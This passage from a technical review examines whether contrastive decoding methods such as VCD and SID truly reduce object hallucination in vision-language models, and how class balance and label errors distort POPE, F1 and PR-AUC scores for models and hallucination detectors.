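The rest of their greedy results split the same way. On COCO, with three models each tested on the three versions of POPE, VCD beat greedy decoding in seven of nine comparisons. On A-OKVQA and GQA, with two models, it lost all 12. Testing only on COCO would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only on GQA.

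Yin and colleagues traced the shift to the degraded pass. The model's yes-rate on random COCO fell from 39.2% to 28.2% with the noisy picture and to 23.6% with SID's reduced image, because the model could no longer detect the objects and answered "no". If noise caused hallucinations, as the theory requires, the yes-rate should have risen with the noisy picture. Subtracting a pass that leans toward "no" pushes the final answer toward "yes", as in the second version of the desk example.

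### Sham methods

If VCD works mainly by producing more "yes" answers, cruder ways of producing them should also work. Yin and colleagues tried two methods that don't help the model interpret the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which amounts to lowering the threshold for answering "yes".

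The table shows accuracy on COCO for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, with the yes-rate in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no method | 87.1 (39.2) | 85.8 (40.4) | 83.6 (42.6) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 81.9 (53.1) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 85.1 (45.1) | 82.3 (47.9) |
| Sham: prompt favoring "yes" | 87.6 (40.2) | 86.2 (41.6) | 83.7 (44.0) |
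| Sham: "yes" on close calls | 89.6 (44.2) | 87.3 (46.5) | 83.6 (50.1) |

Forcing a "yes" answer when "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely beat VCD in all nine COCO comparisons, including those with LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL. The prompt beat SID in eight of nine.

These controls show that a gain of this size on COCO is not evidence of better perception. VCD may still differ from the shams, as results on the other collections suggest. With LLaVA-1.5-13B on adversarial GQA, greedy decoding scored 82.2%, VCD 81.2% and the forced "yes" only 75.9%. The forced "yes" raised the yes-rate to 68.3%, compared with 56.8% for VCD. A fairer control would have the same yes-rate as the method it is compared with.

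### What the plausibility constraint does alone

The original VCD results used sampling, which adds a second problem. Yin and colleagues give the example of a question about a cell phone that isn't in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly here, while sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the constraint discards any token below 9.12%, including "yes", so sampling always returns "no". If nearly all the probability is on "yes" and "no", the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding whenever the more likely answer has a probability of at least 91%.

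Yin and colleagues therefore applied the constraint to ordinary sampling, without a second pass or subtraction. The next table shows their accuracy figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO. All rows except the last use sampling.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no method | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| Constraint alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| ICD | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 |
| SID | 86.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
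| VCD | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| Greedy, no method | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |

ICD's scores match the constraint's to the first decimal place in all three columns, so its misleading instruction seems to have contributed nothing. On the random version, VCD gains 4.2 points over sampling but only 0.7 over greedy decoding. On the adversarial version, it gains 0.9 points over sampling but scores 2.5 points below greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also takes half as much computation because it needs only one pass.

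However, Yin and colleagues overstate the constraint's effect. They write that it accounts for nearly all of the gains and improves performance by about 2.5% on GQA, but their GQA table shows improvements of 1.2 to 1.6 points. VCD gained more than the constraint in all nine comparisons in that table, and the constraint achieved about 70% of VCD's gain on average. The rest of VCD's gain came with a higher yes-rate.

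*Beyond Logits* also supports the point about the constraint, although it proposes a contrastive method itself. In its component test on COCO captions, CHAIRs was 54.1 for regular decoding, 53.4 for VCD without the constraint and 51.8 with it. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the constraint.

### Losses on MME and in captions

A bias toward "yes" should not help when a test doesn't start with a bias toward "no", or when there are no yes/no questions at all. Yin and colleagues checked this on MME and on captions, again with greedy decoding:

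| | MME perception | MME cognition | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no method | 1475.1 | 349.6 | 21.6 | 7.2 |
| VCD | 1389.9 | 294.6 | 25.4 | 8.1 |
| SID | 1396.4 | 304.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 |

Higher is better on MME and lower is better on CHAIR, so both methods did worse on every measure. With sampling, the comparison on MME perception reverses, with VCD scoring 1361.7 against 1282.1 for plain sampling. This resembles the gain Leng and colleagues reported. But the constraint alone scored 1392.4, and greedy decoding scored higher than both.

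### One constant for every question

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, asked whether the contrast contributes anything that depends on the picture. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's 9,000 COCO questions and recorded how far each method moved the yes/no margin. They then replaced the individual shifts with one fixed number added to every margin. Because that number is the same for every picture, adding it can only move the threshold.

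| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the method | 85.04% | 85.04% | 85.89% |
| Accuracy with its mean shift as a constant | 86.48% | 84.93% | 86.43% |
| Accuracy with the best constant | 86.86% | 86.89% | 86.89% |
| Selectivity (AUROC) | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Mean shift on hallucinated "yes" answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Mean shift on correct "yes" answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |

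Greedy decoding scored 85.49%, with a difference of 0.02 points between runs. A constant shift of +0.84 reached 86.86%, beating all three methods. Bendre and colleagues chose and scored the constant on the same questions, which favors it slightly, although fitting one number to 9,000 answers leaves little room for overfitting. The second row of the table avoids this problem because it uses each method's own mean shift, which nobody tuned for accuracy. Replacing VCD's individual shifts with their mean improved accuracy by 1.4 points, so the variation in VCD's shifts from question to question had lowered accuracy.

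The selectivity figures come from a separate test of whether a correction pushes answers away from "yes" more strongly when the object is absent, as a useful correction should. Bendre and colleagues took the model's roughly 3,700 "yes" answers, about 260 of which were hallucinations, and calculated how well the size of the push separated hallucinations from correct answers. VCD's AUROC was 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), which is indistinguishable from chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further toward "yes".

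A score near chance could also mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough. To rule this out, they built an oracle, an artificial correction designed to be selective. It used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether the object is there. The oracle scored 0.885 to 0.889 on the same test. They also mixed small selective shifts into the real ones and found that the test could detect selective shifts 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average shifts.

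The probe results help explain the failure. The probe detected whether the object was present with an AUROC of 0.958 by the eighth of the model's 32 layers. The degraded passes kept much of this information (AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94 at the output), so subtracting a degraded pass from the original cancels much of what a selective correction would need.

ICD and SID did score above chance. ICD's effect is tiny: its mean shifts on hallucinated and correct answers differ by only 0.11, while the typical margin is 3.16. SID's difference is larger, at 1.5, but correct "yes" answers may well start with larger margins, and a shift that grows with the margin would score above chance without ranking the answers any better. SID's published accuracy and yes-rate imply a d′ of about 2.2, slightly below the 2.3 of greedy decoding, so its small gain in accuracy looks like another threshold effect.

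However, the selectivity test covers only questions that the model already answered "yes", whereas VCD changes results mainly by turning "no" into "yes". The averages that Bendre and colleagues report also don't quite fit their description of the shift as uniform. If VCD's mean shift of +1.23 covers all the questions, the mean shift on those answered "no" must have been about −0.4, compared with +3.6 on those answered "yes". The comparison with a constant is stronger evidence because it includes every question.

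### Captions and random noise

Bendre and colleagues then evaluated captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models. Each cell gives CHAIRs followed by CHAIRi, with β set to 0.1 where it applies.

| | Greedy | Sampling | Constraint alone | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 / 13.9 | 57.4 / 17.3 | 53.4 / 16.3 | 57.2 / 17.4 | 51.8 / 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.8 / 7.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 29.6 / 9.9 |
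| InternVL3-8B | 29.4 / 8.1 | 33.5 / 9.1 | 29.7 / 8.4 | 33.5 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 9.3 |

All three models hallucinated least with greedy decoding. The constraint alone beat both contrastive methods on the two newer models, but SID beat it on LLaVA.

Another control replaced the difference between the two passes with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. On LLaVA, noise matched to VCD gave a CHAIRs of 51.4, versus 57.2 for VCD itself. Noise matched to SID gave 51.5, versus 51.8 for SID. The matched noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 0.38 for VCD, so this control is close to using the constraint alone. Still, these captions were worse with VCD's actual contrast than with random noise.

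Their evidence on individual words is less convincing. Among the object words in the captions, all three methods raised the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them. But raising a word's logit makes it more likely to appear in the caption, so counting only written words favors this result. Among the top ten candidates at each step, whether written or not, the methods lowered the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they raised them in six of nine combinations of model and method, although three of the six were within a percentage point of an even split.

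The direction of a word's shift also matters less than its size relative to the shifts of alternative words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive in *CONCOR* that contrastive decoding favors a real object over a hallucinated one only if the real object's logit gains more. By that standard, SID helped somewhat in Bendre and colleagues' data, since it raised real objects more than hallucinated ones on average in all three models. VCD did not show this pattern.

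### Later methods that report gains

Researchers have continued to publish contrastive methods with better scores. *ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest reply to the critics so far. Its method, attention-steerable contrastive decoding, alters the model's attention in two passes and contrasts them. One pass is meant to strengthen the model's use of the picture, and the other plays down the parts of the picture the model attends to most. Wang and colleagues tested five models, with a greedy baseline for each. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE rose from 85.37% to 86.53%, and CHAIRs fell from 53.2 to 35.6.

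Wang and colleagues' main POPE results omit yes-rates, but accuracy and F1 together imply that recall rose from about 77% to 84% and the false positive rate from about 6% to 11%. The false positive rate also rose in three of the other four models. The 1.2-point gain is slightly smaller than the one Bendre and colleagues obtained from a constant on the same model, so it is not evidence of better discrimination.

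The drop in CHAIR is harder to dismiss. It is large, it appears in all five models, and a preference for the word "yes" can't explain it. Shorter or less complete captions could explain it, but the main results don't report caption length or recall.

Wang and colleagues also reran the older methods with greedy decoding. VCD worsened CHAIR on all three models they tried and lowered POPE accuracy on two of them, which supports the critics. On the third, LLaVA-NeXT, it raised POPE accuracy from 83.93% to 84.86%.

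Other recent papers omit more of what a reader needs. *Beyond Logits* moves the subtraction from the logits to the attention weights and drops the constraint. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) keeps the constraint and compares its method with VCD and regular decoding. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) masks the most prominent part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. It reports 81.9% accuracy on adversarial questions with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 79.4% for VCD and 77.4% for regular decoding.

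| Main POPE results | Greedy baseline | Yes-rate | Image collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ASCD* | Yes | No, but accuracy and F1 imply it | Not named |
| *Beyond Logits* | No, sampling | No, but precision and recall imply it | COCO |
| *Layer Contrastive Decoding* | No, sampling | No, but precision and recall imply it | COCO, A-OKVQA, GQA |
| *Mask What Matters* | No, "regular" decoding | No | COCO, A-OKVQA, GQA |

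Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) report their results more fully in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, giving greedy baselines, all three image collections and the distance of the yes-rate from 50%. Their method, which is not contrastive, takes the answer from whichever layer scores best on a measure of reliability. The added detail lets readers see that the method shifts answers toward "no", the opposite of VCD's bias. With LLaVA-1.5, it raised accuracy on adversarial GQA from 69.4% to 79.6%, where the yes-rate had been 77%. On popular COCO, where the yes-rate was already close to balanced, the method lowered it from 53% to 42%, and accuracy slipped from 86.0% to 85.8%.

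Their greedy baseline on adversarial GQA is also more than 11 points below the 80.9% that Yin and colleagues measured for what appears to be the same model. That gap is larger than the gain from any method in this dispute.

Independent testing in *CONCOR* offers some support for AvisC, a newer contrastive method that alters the model's visual representations according to attention. AvisC raised recall from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the false positive rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. A threshold shift can't improve both rates. The constraint might explain part of the gain if the baseline used sampling, because removing random errors also improves both. SID raised recall to 78.3% and the false positive rate to 8.9%, and it had the highest accuracy of the methods tested. *CONCOR* attributes SID's gain to yes-bias, but that label understates the result, since recall rose by about four points and the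 false positive rate by less than one.

### How far the critique reaches

The evidence against VCD is strong for LLaVA-1.5, but most of it comes from that model family. Yin and colleagues used Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023. Bendre and colleagues added Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 for captions, but their constant-shift test, selectivity test and layer analysis cover only LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO questions. They acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

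The two papers also did not test the later methods. Yin and colleagues' claim that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination is therefore too broad for contrastive decoding as a whole. SID's results make it doubtful even for the original three methods.

The little evidence on VCD from newer models is not encouraging. *Beyond Logits* tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from 2025, and found that 12.8% of outputs on POPE and 69.2% on MME were malformed, including endless loops of non-English text.

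## Class balance and rare hallucinations

Every POPE score discussed so far comes from a test in which half of the questions are about objects that are present. Let π be the share of positive cases, H the recall and F the false positive rate. H and F are each calculated within one class, so if π changes but the cases in each class are of the same kind as before, H and F stay the same, along with anything calculated from them alone. Measures that pool the counts from both classes change with π.

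| Measure | Formula | Changes with π? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | H | No |
| False positive rate | F | No |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ (H + 1 − F) | No |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of H against F | No |
| Accuracy | πH + (1 − π)(1 − F) | Yes |
| Yes-rate | πH + (1 − π)F | Yes |
| Precision | πH / [πH + (1 − π)F] | Yes |
| F1 | 2πH / [π + πH + (1 − π)F] | Yes |

In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) took a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% and lowered π from 50% to 0.1%. Precision fell from 88.9% to 0.8% and F1 from 84.2% to 1.6%, while balanced accuracy stayed at 85%. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% because the classifier was right more often on negative cases, which had become more common. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Chicco and Jurman prefer to F1, has the same problem as F1 and fell from 0.70 to 0.07.

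A model that always answers yes has H = F = 1, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). This is 66.7% on balanced POPE, 18% when π is 10%, and 95% when π is 90%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proved that a classifier with no information about individual cases gets its best expected F1 by calling all of them positive, so the baseline for judging an F1 score changes with π.

### How the ranking reverses at 10%

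A change in π can reverse the ranking of InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-3B, two of the models from the first section. InternVL2.5-26B has a recall of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 14.4%, compared with 79.7% and 2.7% for PaliGemma2-3B. Neuhaus and Hein found that InternVL2.5-26B had the higher F1 on balanced POPE, 90.1% to 87.4%.

If only 100 of 1,000 questions were about objects that are present, InternVL2.5-26B would, at the same rates, correctly confirm about 93 of them and wrongly confirm 130 absent ones. PaliGemma2-3B would correctly confirm about 80 and wrongly confirm 24. PaliGemma2-3B would then score 20 points higher on F1, at 78.2% against 57.8%.

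| | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, InternVL2.5-26B | **89.9** | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| F1, PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | **78.2** | **35.9** |
| F1, always yes | 66.7 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy, InternVL2.5-26B | **89.5** | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy, PaliGemma2-3B | 88.5 | **95.6** | **97.2** |
| Precision, InternVL2.5-26B | 86.6 | 41.8 | 6.1 |
| Precision, PaliGemma2-3B | **96.8** | **76.8** | **23.2** |

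(The first F1 is 89.9, not 90.1, because it comes from averaged counts.)

The two models tie on F1 when π is about 40% and on accuracy when it is about 46%, but PaliGemma2-3B has the higher precision at every π. The odds that a "yes" is right are π / (1 − π) multiplied by H / F. The first factor is the same for both models, while H / F is 29.9 for PaliGemma2-3B and 6.5 for InternVL2.5-26B.

The ranking by balanced accuracy doesn't reverse either, which is a weakness here. InternVL2.5-26B stays one point ahead at every π, although when π is 10% it would make about 137 errors per 1,000 questions and PaliGemma2-3B about 44. A measure that ignores π is useful for comparing tests, but relying on it can lead to choosing the wrong model for a particular use.

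### Why a balanced test may not match use

No single value of π is correct for all questions about pictures. If a picture contains four of COCO's 80 kinds of object and someone asks about all 80, π is 5%. People probably ask more often about things they have reason to think are there, which would raise π, perhaps above 50%. If a paper publishes H and F, readers can use the value of π that fits their own case.

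In reference checking, π is clearly low because most references are real. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that flag made-up citations, so its positive class is "hallucinated". If 2% of references are made up, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. That implies a detection rate about twice the false positive rate, which would give a precision of about 67% on a balanced test.

These projections assume that H and F carry over to the new setting. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested this assumption with a detector unrelated to hallucination. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of cases, one with 82% positives and the other with 100%. On a third set, with 10.5% positives, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% predicted by the formula.

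But H and F do not always stay the same across test sets, because the cases within a class can change too. POPE's three versions all have a π of 50%, but models are more likely to wrongly report some absent objects than others. InternVL2.5-26B's false positive rate is about six times as high on the adversarial version as on the random one. PaliGemma2-3B's rises by a similar factor, from 10 of the 1,500 absent objects to 64.

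The two models tie on F1 at a π of about 16% with the random absent objects and 52% with the harder, adversarial ones. On adversarial POPE, PaliGemma2-3B therefore leads even at a π of 50%, by 86.6% to 85.9%. At 10% it leads with either set, so the reversal there doesn't depend on how POPE chose the absent objects.

### Tests with only one class

A test can also have a π of 0% or 100%. Recall or the false positive rate is then undefined, and a model can get a perfect score by giving the same response every time.

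Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, studied abstention with a test on which the right response is always to abstain. The test has 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each with an empty space where supporting text would go. Any answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that always abstained would score 100%.

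Hintsanen compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a "gate", a separate program that blocks weakly supported answers. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model. Hintsanen concludes that the gate guarantees a minimum level of abstention regardless of the model's capability. He says the test measures whether a method enforces abstention, not whether answers are true.

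The results support that narrow claim, but the design of the gate made success likely. The gate averages three signals: agreement between repeated answers, stability when the question is reworded, and overlap with the supporting text. With no supporting text, the third signal is always zero, so the gate lets an answer through only if the other two, which each range from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1.35.

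A second set of 50 questions adds the missing class. Ten can be answered from the supplied text, and the model should abstain on the other 40 because the text is missing, contradictory or irrelevant. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published figures.

| | Accuracy | Answerable, answered correctly | Unanswerable, abstained | Balanced accuracy |
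|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 62% | 10 of 10 | 21 of 40 | 76% |
| Instruction | 98% | 9 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 95% |
| Gate | 80% | 10 of 10 | 30 of 40 | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 9 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 95% |
| Always abstain | 80% | 0 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 50% |

On the mixed set, the instruction made the model decline a question it could have answered, which the 100-question test could not have shown. The mixed set has only ten answerable questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such refusals runs from under 1% to about 45%. Accuracy is still a poor guide because 80% of the questions call for abstention. Always abstaining would score 80%, the same as the gate with GPT-4o-mini and better than the 76% it gets with GPT-3.5-turbo. Neither set gives credit for correct answers from memory without supporting text, and those are the answers the gate seems most likely to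 block by mistake.

### Detectors and the accuracy of doing nothing

Some mitigation methods use a detector, a program that flags which parts of a text are hallucinated so that another program can remove them. Most of what a model writes is usually correct, so a detector's test cases are naturally imbalanced.

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to classify each object named in an image description as correct or hallucinated. It uses the model's attention and confidence, the object's position in the text, and how often the text repeats it. Hallucinated objects are a small minority at most positions and tend to come late in a description, so the imbalance is most severe near the start. A detector that called every object correct would be over 84% accurate.

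Zohrabi and colleagues also tested versions of the detector in which random noise replaced some or all of its inputs.

| Inputs replaced with noise | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Attention | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| All | 84.6% | 50.1% |

The version that received only noise had slightly higher accuracy than the one without attention data. But its AUROC was no better than chance, while the other version's AUROC showed that it could still distinguish real from hallucinated objects fairly well.

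The detector's F1 of 94.1% also makes it look better than it is. Correct objects are the positive class and make up about 84% of the cases, so calling every object correct would give an F1 of about 91%. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the detector caught only about 60% of the hallucinated objects. Its high AUROC suggests that a different threshold would catch many more, though it would also cause more false alarms.

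Zohrabi and colleagues compare this F1 with 80.8% for EAZY, a detector from *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025). EAZY's score comes from 200 pictures chosen because they consistently cause hallucinations, with 333 real and 284 hallucinated objects. They consider the results directly comparable because all the pictures come from COCO. However, the published figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 78% for both detectors, so the 13-point gap in F1 comes largely from the difference in class balance. HaloProbe may still be the better detector, since EAZY's pictures could be harder, but only a test on the same pictures would show that. The comparison with an earlier detector tested on random COCO pictures is fairer, and there HaloProbe has the higher AUROC, 93.5% against 90.2%.

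In another of their experiments, class balance reversed a result. They trained the main part of the detector twice, once on the natural mix of objects and once on a mix with equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects at each position. They then tested both versions on both mixes.

| Training mix | Accuracy, natural test | AUROC, natural test | Accuracy, balanced test | AUROC, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
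| Natural | **89.8%** | 92.2% | 72.5% | 87.6% |
| Balanced | 87.2% | **92.3%** | **77.6%** | **87.7%** |

Accuracy is higher for whichever version was trained on the same mix as the test. AUROC barely differs between the versions, which suggests that balanced training mostly moved the threshold. AUROC falls by almost five points from the natural test to the balanced one, even though it doesn't depend on π. Balancing at each position changed which objects were in each class, so position no longer helped to tell the classes apart.

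### Precision-recall curves

Researchers who study rare hallucinations often replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve. It also runs through every possible threshold, but it plots precision against recall. The area under it, PR-AUC, is usually calculated as average precision:

- Average precision = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) × Pₘ

Pₘ and Rₘ are the precision and recall at the *m*-th threshold, starting from the strictest, and R₀ is 0. In practice, this means averaging the precision at each true positive in the ranking.

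Suppose a detector ranks ten tokens by suspicion, and the two hallucinated ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. AUROC is 0.875, because the hallucinated token has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct token. If ten correct tokens with the same score replace each correct token, the second hallucinated token drops to 22nd place and average precision falls to (1/1 + 2/22) / 2, or 0.55, while AUROC stays at 0.875.

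The chance level also changes with class balance. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any balance, but its expected PR-AUC is about π, the share of positive cases. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the same distribution of scores has an average precision of 0.918 when half the cases are positive and 0.463 when 5% are. It recommends reporting π with the score.

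A useless detector can have a high PR-AUC when most answers are hallucinated, because the PR-AUC expected by chance equals the share of hallucinated answers. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested nine detectors on the answers of five vision-language models. One detector, RadFlag, had its highest PR-AUC, 73.1%, on MedGemma-4B's answers. But 76.5% of those answers were hallucinated, so RadFlag did worse than chance, and its AUROC of 37.0% was its lowest for any model. The benchmark uses AUROC as its main measure and compares PR-AUC only between detectors tested on the same model.

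### When 2.4% of tokens are the target

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. Their detectors use a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In answers from SmolLM2, a small open model, hallucinations began at 265 of 10,985 test tokens (2.4%).

| Detector | AUROC | PR-AUC |
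|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, one token at a time | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Main model, reads the whole sequence | 0.895 | 0.362 |
| Earlier method based on attention | **0.931** | **0.371** |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.024 |

In Gupta and Buscaldi's results, the simple baseline beats the main model on AUROC but loses to it on PR-AUC. They treat PR-AUC as the primary measure because AUROC can overstate performance when positives are rare, and they emphasize that a PR-AUC of 0.362 is 15 times the chance level. The earlier method, which they reimplemented, beats both the baseline and the main model on both measures.

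An AUROC of 0.9 gives little idea of what using the baseline would be like. At its chosen threshold, it found 39% of the onsets, and only 32% of its flags were right, with about 103 correct flags and 220 false ones. Its false positive rate was still only about 2%, because there were more than 10,000 other tokens. The main model found fewer onsets, about 61, but also raised fewer false flags, about 52.

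The differences between these detectors may not be reliable, because each result comes from a single training run. In a later check, Gupta and Buscaldi gave the baseline hidden states from ten randomly chosen parts of the model instead of the ten they had selected. The baseline's PR-AUC rose to 0.380, higher than that of any detector in the table, while its AUROC fell to 0.854. An arbitrary choice of inputs mattered more than the difference between the detectors, and which version was better again depended on the measure.

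### Is PR-AUC better when hallucinations are rare?

Researchers cite class imbalance as a reason for choosing either AUROC or PR-AUC. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses AUROC because it is robust to class imbalance. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both but calls PR-AUC more informative because hallucinated tokens are sparse. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for PR-AUC, which is that a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms when negatives are very common.

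McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong basis for the choice. They showed that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives:

- AUROC = 1 − average of F(*t*)
- PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(*t*) / Y(*t*)

Both averages use the score of each positive case in turn as the threshold *t*. F(*t*) is the false positive rate at that threshold, and Y(*t*) is the share of all cases scored above it. Y(*t*) is small when the threshold is high, so dividing by it gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

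They then considered a mistake in which a negative case ranks just above a positive one. Correcting it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. For example, suppose ten tokens are ranked and the two hallucinated ones are second and last. Moving either one up a place raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. Average precision starts at 0.35 and rises to 0.60 if the second token moves up, but only to 0.36 if the last one does.

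The better measure therefore depends on how people will use the scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC when false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking matters, as when an editor has time to check only a few flagged passages. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive case is worse, or when researchers compare methods without a particular use in mind. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that PR-AUC favors improvements in groups where positives are more common. For image descriptions, PR-AUC could therefore reward better detection near the end of the text more than near the start.

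McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed PR-AUC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. McDermott and colleagues also answer the complaint that AUROC looks too high when positives are rare. They argue that a measure for choosing between two models should be judged by whether it rewards the right improvements, not by how high its values are.

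That answer works for comparing detectors, but someone deciding whether to use one also needs to know what share of its flags will be right. Neither area gives that share. Calculating it requires the recall and false positive rate at the chosen threshold and an estimate of π for the text the detector will check. For example, at the simple baseline's rates on SmolLM2, about 32% of flags are right when 2.4% of tokens are onsets, but only about 8% would be right if onsets were as rare as the 0.48% that Gupta and Buscaldi found in answers from Mistral-7B.

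## Wrong labels and imperfect judges

POPE's false positive rate does not change with class balance, but like every other score on the test, it depends on COCO's labels. If COCO lists a motorcycle where the picture shows only a scooter, a model that correctly says there is no motorcycle is marked wrong. Tests with free-form answers have a similar weakness, because they usually rely on another model to decide which answers are hallucinated.

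### Checking POPE by hand

For RePOPE, the corrected version of the test, Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for every question. The original "yes" labels were much less reliable than the "no" labels.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random version | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
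| "No", popular version | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial version | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve lookalikes, such as parsley labeled as broccoli or a kite carried over the shoulder labeled as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels involve things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. COCO's annotators disagreed, for example, on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

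RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. These changes affect many more "yes" questions than "no" questions, so only about 43% of the remaining questions have "yes" as the correct answer.

About 140 of the 1,500 questions labeled "yes" (9.3%) have the wrong label. A model that correctly answered "no" to all of these could not have a recall above 90.7% on POPE. InternVL2.5-26B had a recall of 93.5%, so it must have said "yes" to at least 40 objects that are not in the pictures, and POPE counted each of those answers as correct. On the random version of POPE, a model that made no mistakes and gave COCO's answer to the ambiguous questions would have an F1 of about 95.0%. InternVL2.5-26B already scored 94.7%, which leaves almost no room to measure an improvement.

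False positives on the random version nearly doubled for most of the 17 models after the correction. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111 and Ovis2-8B from 22 to 45, because the lookalikes now count as absent objects. On the adversarial version, InternVL2.5-26B's false positives fell from 361 to 317, because some of the objects it had supposedly invented were present or ambiguous. These changes nearly cancel in the average over the three versions, and InternVL2.5-26B's false positive rate moved only from 14.4% to 13.9%.

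### Why F1 rankings changed most

The ranking by F1 changed much more than the rankings by precision or recall. The table shows averages over the three versions, with F1 in percent and its rank among the 17 models in brackets.

| Model | F1, POPE | F1, RePOPE | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) | 98 → 12 | 217 → 215 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) | 210 → 64 | 76 → 77 |
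| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) | 206 → 56 | 86 → 84 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) | 254 → 78 | 64 → 60 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) | 305 → 117 | 40 → 44 |

Precision and recall mostly follow the yes-rate, which ranged from 40% to 58% across models on the original labels. These gaps are wide enough that label errors rarely change how the models rank on either metric. F1 scores were much closer, with all 17 models within 4.4 points of each other, because false negatives and false positives nearly cancel. Label errors that fall mainly in one class upset this balance. PaliGemma2-3B lost 188 of its 305 false negatives when the labels changed, whereas InternVL2.5-26B had only 98 to begin with.

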